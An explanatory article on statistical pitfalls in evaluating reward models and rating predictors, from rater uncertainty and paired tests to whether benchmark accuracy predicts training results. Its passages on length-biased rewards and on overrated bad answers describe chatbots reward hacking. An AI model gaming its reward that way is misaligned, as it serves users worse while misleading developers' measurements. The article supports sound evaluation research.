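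Resampling items alone leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of raters. Suppose the same five people rate all 1,000 items, and strictness varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The choice of people then gives the overall mean rating a standard error of 0.22. If the items' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the choice of items adds only 0.03. A bootstrap over items would capture only the 0.03, so a predictor's average error could look far more certain than it is.

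To account for variation among raters and items, researchers resample both and keep each rater's ratings together. With five raters, the result is still rough, because five people can't show much about how a population varies.

### Comparing two predictors on the same ratings

Confidence intervals for two predictors can overlap even when one is clearly better. If both are scored against the same ratings, an odd rating lowers both scores, and most of this shared noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The right test is a paired one, based on the difference between the predictors' scores on each item.

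Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two predictions for item $i$ and $h_i$ the human rating. The difference in squared error is

$$(h_i-a_i)^2-(h_i-b_i)^2 = 2\,(b_i-a_i)\left(h_i-\frac{a_i+b_i}{2}\right)$$

If the two predictions are equal, the difference is zero however noisy the rating is. Noise in $h_i$ affects the difference only in proportion to the gap between the predictions, $b_i-a_i$. Let $g$ be the root mean square of that gap over all items and $s$ the predictors' typical RMSE. If the gap is unrelated to the size of the errors, the standard error of the difference in mean squared error over $n$ items is about

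$$\frac{2\,g\,s}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose two predictors each have an RMSE of about 0.9 on 1,000 items, and their predictions typically differ by 0.1. The paired standard error of the difference in their mean squared errors is 0.006. Treating the two mean squared errors as independent would give about 0.051 for normally distributed errors, nine times as large. Researchers who ignored the pairing would need about 80 times as many items to get the same standard error.

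When two reward models are compared on pairwise accuracy, only the pairs on which they choose differently affect the gap between them. Suppose one model is right on 76% of 1,000 pairs and the other on 74%. If they choose differently on 60 pairs, the better model must be right on 40 of these and the other on 20. The standard error of the 2-point lead is then 0.8 points, and the lead is convincing. If they choose differently on 300 pairs, the split is 160 to 140, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

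The bootstrap can also compare two predictors on any statistic. The researcher scores both predictors on each resampled set, records the difference, and uses the recorded differences to form a confidence interval.

### Whether the Netflix ranking was luck

Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, argue that chance decided part of the contest's final order. They asked people to rate film trailers several times and found that the ratings varied. They then treated each Netflix rating as one draw from a range of ratings that the user might have given, which makes each team's RMSE uncertain as well. If two teams' RMSEs are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, their formula for the probability that the order is wrong is

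$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and team 1 has the lower RMSE. They put the uncertainty at 0.0006 for every team. The paper labels this a variance, but its results make sense only if it is the standard deviation. By this method, there is a 24% chance that third and fourth place are in the wrong order, and a chance of 41% to 50% for any two places from ninth to twelfth. Jasberg and Sizov conclude that entry into the top ten might have been mere chance.

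The method doesn't account for the scores being paired. It adds the two variances, which is correct for independent scores, but all the teams predicted the same ratings. The correct variance of the difference also subtracts twice the covariance, which is large because an unusual rating raises every team's error.

Dividing the earlier standard error by $2s$ converts it from squared error to RMSE and gives $g/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is 1,408,789 for the test set. Jasberg and Sizov's probabilities imply that third place led fourth by about 0.0006 and ninth led tenth by about 0.0001. The table shows the paired results for different typical gaps between two teams' predictions.

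| Typical gap in stars | Standard error of the lead | Chance 3rd and 4th are in the wrong order | Chance 9th and 10th are in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00008 | below 0.01% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.00017 | 0.02% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0.00025 | 0.9% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 0.00084 | 24% | 45% |

Jasberg and Sizov's figures would be right only if the teams' predictions typically differed by a whole star, which is impossible in practice. Averaging two sets of predictions gives a mean squared error $g^2/4$ lower than the average of their errors, where $g$ is the root-mean-square gap between the two sets. With a gap of one star, the teams in third and fourth place could have reached an RMSE of 0.70 by averaging their predictions. Even with a gap of 0.3 stars, they would have reached about 0.845 and easily beaten the winners. Many teams did merge, and none came close to 0.845, so the real gaps were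 probably nearer 0.1 or 0.2 stars.

Third place therefore almost certainly had a better system than fourth. The order around tenth place remains doubtful, as Jasberg and Sizov claimed, but less doubtful than they calculated. Luck decided first place under either method. The two leading teams scored 0.856704 and 0.856714, a gap of about an eighth of a standard error if their predictions typically differed by 0.1 stars.

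## Whether reported accuracy predicts usefulness

A better benchmark score is worth having only if the predictor then works better for its intended use. The errors that matter depend on whether a company uses the predictor to estimate how satisfied its users are on average, to pick the best of several answers before the user sees one, or to supply the reward for training a chatbot.

Random errors on single conversations mostly cancel out in an average over many. If a predictor's random error is typically 1 point per conversation, the random error in its average over 10,000 conversations is about 0.01. A constant error doesn't cancel out, so anyone relying on the average should check the predictor's mean error. A company comparing two chatbots needs to check it for each one, because a predictor that overrates long answers favours the chatbot that writes more.

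When a company uses a predictor's scores to choose one answer to show, only the highest-scored answer matters. Suppose a chatbot writes ten answers of different quality, which form 45 pairs. A predictor that orders the best nine correctly but scores the worst answer highest gets 36 pairs right, or 80%, yet the company shows the worst answer. It would do better with a predictor that always scores the best answer highest and orders the other nine at random, even though that predictor gets only about 27 pairs right, or 60%.

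Training a chatbot on a reward model also changes the answers that the model has to score. Suppose a reward model gives each answer its true score plus 0.2 points for every 100 words. If the answers in each test pair differ in length by about 50 words, the longer answer gains only about 0.1 points over the other, and this rarely changes which one wins. A chatbot trained on this reward could gain 2 points by writing 1,000 more words, without giving better answers. The test pairs didn't include such large differences in length, so the reported accuracy would not reflect this problem.

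### Accuracy and best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling means picking the highest-scored of $n$ answers. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of this method, using reward models whose quality they could control. They trained ten from the same language model, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a different share of the training pairs for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations.

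The researchers measured each copy's accuracy on RewardBench, then used the copy to improve a chatbot through best-of-n sampling and through PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared the chatbot's gain with the gain from using the "true" reward model:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{J_{\text{copy}}-J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{truth}}-J_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $J$ is the average score that the "true" reward model gives the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot starts at 1.0, reaches 1.6 with the copy and would reach 2.0 with the "true" model, the share is 60%.

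The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results, and the most accurate copy often wasn't the best one to use. Its reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a copy chosen at random from the nine.

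How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the test prompts. For best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a 0.61 correlation with results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. With PPO, accuracy on maths prompts predicted maths results no better than accuracy on other prompts did. Wen and colleagues also found that PPO results depended more on whether a reward model could tell top answers from middling ones, while best-of-n results depended more on whether it could tell middling answers from poor ones. Testing with more answers per prompt raised the correlations, even with the same labelling budget.

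Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven standard tests covering subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average results across the seven tests.

### Accuracy and training

Scores on the same benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version trained directly on preference pairs without a reward model, averaged 60.3. The reward models that were related to Tulu and trained on similar prompts all produced chatbots about as good as the DPO version, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

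Reward models built on a different starting model did much worse, including some with very high benchmark scores. Changing the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot didn't remove the gap. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse.

It isn't clear why this shared lineage matters. In the best-of-n test, which used answers from the same Tulu model, the benchmark predicted the results well across many kinds of reward model. The unrelated reward models could therefore probably score Tulu's original answers accurately, and may have become less accurate only after training changed those answers.

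The plateau may also be partly due to how the researchers reported the results. For each reward model, they gave results for the best intermediate version of the chatbot across several settings. This hides any later decline, where a flawed reward model would do the most damage.

### Reward variance

Two reward models with the same accuracy can train a chatbot at very different speeds. In a simple model of training, each possible answer $y$ has a number called a logit, and raising it makes the answer more likely. Reinforcement learning changes the logit at the rate

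$$\text{rate} = \pi(y)\,\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the chatbot currently gives this answer, $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the chatbot's current answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. If one reward model scores these answers 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.5 and the answers' logits change at rates of +0.25 and −0.25. If another scores them 0.55 and 0.45, the rates are only +0.025 and −0.025. Both reward models are 100% accurate, but the chatbot learns ten times more slowly from the second.

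A less accurate reward model can be better for a short training run. Suppose one reward model always scores the good and bad answers 1 point apart, but prefers the good answer on only 80% of prompts. On average, it pushes the chatbot towards the good answer $0.8-0.2=0.6$ times as strongly as a perfectly accurate model with the same gap. A perfectly accurate model with a gap of 0.1 points pushes only 0.1 times as strongly, so the chatbot would at first improve one-sixth as fast with it. With enough training, the accurate model would still produce the better chatbot.

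Razin, Wang and colleagues made the general argument in *What makes a reward model a good teacher?* (2025). As Malik and colleagues summarise it, the result of training depends on both a reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary across the chatbot's answers to the same prompt. As with average margins, comparing this variance between reward models requires a common scale. The variance also depends on the chatbot, because one chatbot's answers may be easier to tell apart than another's.

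### Errors that help and errors that harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used the rate formula to show that some errors do no harm and others speed up training.

An incorrect score for an answer usually does little damage if it is below the average score of the chatbot's current answers, because training makes the answer less likely whether its score is slightly or far below that average. An error also matters little if the chatbot almost never gives the answer, because training changes an answer's probability at a rate proportional to that probability.

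The helpful error is to underrate a mediocre answer that the chatbot gives often. The table uses numbers from one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, and its last two columns show how fast each answer's logit changes at the start of training.

| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Rate with true rewards | Rate if the mediocre answer gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
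| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad answers | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's because the chatbot gives the mediocre answer more often. The best answer becomes less likely at first, and the chatbot gets stuck giving the mediocre one. With the wrong reward of −1 for the mediocre answer, only the best answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by correct rewards can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough.

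Overrating a bad answer is harmful. If the bad answer scores higher than the best one, training can lead the chatbot to always give the bad answer, which researchers call reward hacking. If the bad answer scores above the chatbot's average but below the best answer, and the chatbot gives it often, the chatbot can keep giving it for a long time.

The proof covers a single prompt and a much simpler model than a real chatbot. It also assumes the answers are unrelated. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning to give the mediocre answer need not hinder the model in learning the best one.

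The same effect occurred in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, when it had to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start its answer with a verb. When one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for following either one could leave the model following only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both taught the model both instructions in only about half the runs, and in the rest it learned neither.

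### Thirteen reward models and four chatbots

Shang and colleagues then tested how well accuracy predicts training results. They trained four small language models on everyday requests, using each of 13 reward models. They measured improvement with the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM. They also used ArmoRM to label the better answer in each test pair, so the main results involved no human judgment.

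The paper compares ordinary accuracy with a "harm-aware" version, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer scores below the average of the chatbot's own answers. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and the improvement in ArmoRM's scores across the 13 reward models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Language model | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
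|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With 13 reward models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.3, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The harm-aware measure clearly helped on only one of the four language models. Shang and colleagues conclude that predicting which reward model will work best is still unsolved.

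Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results worse than accuracy on the training prompts for all four language models. For example, RM-Gemma-2B came second or third out of 13 for three of the four language models. It picked the right answer on only 39% of RewardBench 2 prompts but ranked 78% of pairs correctly on the training prompts. ArmoRM labelled the answers in both tests, so a difference in judges can't explain why RewardBench 2 predicted worse. Shang and colleagues attribute it to the prompts, since those in RewardBench 2 cover things that came up less often in the language models' training.

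The best reward model for one chatbot can be the worst for another. The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward produced the largest improvement in OLMo but the worst results in the other three chatbots, two of which ended up worse than before training. When a GPT model compared the chatbots trained on this reward model with their original versions, OLMo won 63% of the time and the smaller Llama won 0.9%. An accuracy figure measured without reference to the chatbot could not have predicted both results.

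### How much depends on the judge

The researchers repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama with a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, as the source of true scores. By the same calculation, the correlation between accuracy on the training prompts and improvement rises from −0.1 to 0.8.

Part of the rise probably comes from similarity between the new judge and some of the reward models. Five of the 13 reward models used for training belonged to the same Skywork series as the new judge, and they took the top five places. With ArmoRM as the judge, none of the five ranked in the top four. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.5. If a judge's ratings are biased towards related reward models, those models' measured accuracy and their chatbots' scores both rise, which by itself creates a correlation.

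In the GPT comparisons, the larger Llama had its lowest win rate (65%) with the reward model that was most accurate on the training prompts, and its highest (77%) with the least accurate one. Across the 13 results, the Spearman correlation between GPT's win rates and ArmoRM's scores was only about 0.5. A measure of accuracy that ranked the results exactly as one of these did would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the other.

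Frick and colleagues trained a language model with several reward models and put the resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where visitors voted on their answers. Of the measures in Preference Proxy Evaluations, pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted how well the chatbots did. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results.

Accuracy on individual pairs predicted a reward model's usefulness in training better than its ability to rank whole language models did. This makes sense because all the answers in training come from one chatbot. A reward model that only recognised the style of the best language models could rank the models perfectly. But it would give one chatbot's answers nearly equal scores, and training on those scores would improve the chatbot very little.

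Frick and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence on what people will like, but it somewhat favours their own benchmark because the votes used to measure accuracy came from the same website as the votes on the finished chatbots. A company with a different kind of user might find the benchmark less predictive.

### When the choice of correlation changes the verdict

Whether a study looks successful can also depend on how it measures the match between two rankings. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. It uses pairs of answers that are both of good general quality, but only one answer in each pair meets that user's needs.

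One paper tested whether its benchmark predicts usefulness by using each of six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO on a very small language model. A larger language model then judged whether the answers met each user's needs.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
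| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| internlm2-20b | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| internlm2-1_8b | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

For best-of-16, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is only 0.26. About a third of random orders would score at least that high. But the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure taken from search engine research, is 0.92, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is a faithful predictor.

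NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the list. In this study, the reward model that did best in practice is worth 63 points, and the others are worth 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. Each value counts in full if the benchmark puts that model first and for progressively less if it puts the model lower. NDCG divides the total by the highest possible total:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{6} v_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum in the ideal order}}$$

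where $v_i$ is the value of the model that the benchmark ranks in place $i$.

The benchmark put the right model first, which guarantees an NDCG of at least 0.90, even if the other five models are in reverse order. In that case, the Spearman correlation would be −0.14. A random order gets an NDCG of 0.70 on average, and the worst possible order gets 0.50. The two older benchmarks in the comparison got 0.66 and 0.70, so they did no better than chance.

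NDCG is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to choose a reward model. But with six models, a random ranking has a one in six chance of putting the best model first. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by pointing out that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the accuracies precise, but the small number of reward models still limits the evidence that accuracy predicts usefulness.

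The PPO results may also be unstable. Before training, the chatbot scored between 0.12 and 0.15 on lifestyle, arts and society questions. After training with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it scored 0.36 on lifestyle but only 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society. Another training run might have put the six models in a different order.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Use | Judge of the results | Correlation with accuracy |
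|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Reward model | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Reward model | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Standard tests | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Shang and colleagues, training prompts | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Reward model | −0.2 to 0.3 (Spearman) |
| Shang and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Reward model | −0.9 to 0.2 (Spearman) |
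| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model | 0.26 (Spearman) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model | 0.37 (Spearman) |

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. With six reward models, a correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.9, so Ma and colleagues' best-of-16 result doesn't contradict any of the others.

Malik and colleagues also included reward models ranging from very weak to the best available, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. If a developer were choosing among models with a quarter of that spread in scores, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.40, according to the formula for range restriction. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong, so there were few other differences that could affect usefulness.

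Nine of the 13 reward models improved Qwen3-1.7B-Base by amounts within 2% of one another. A Spearman correlation gives the order of those nine as much weight as the gap between them and internlm2-1_8b-reward, which made the chatbot worse. Accuracy could help people avoid bad reward models even if it can't rank the good ones, and the plateau Malik and colleagues reported suggests the same.

Wen and colleagues found that higher accuracy on RewardBench predicted better training results, while Frick and colleagues found the opposite among top models. The results may conflict because developers tune their models to RewardBench. Wen and colleagues made their reward models for the experiment, whereas public models compete on the leaderboard. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' models than for their own, and they take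 this as a possible sign of such tuning.

The effect of lineage is harder to reconcile. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, a Llama-based reward model worked best for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and one built on Qwen3-1.7B came sixth. Malik and colleagues measured success mostly with tests of skills, while Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores for everyday answers. An unrelated reward model might damage the skills without making the answers less appealing, but nobody has yet applied both measures to the same chatbots. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the published reward model as it is.
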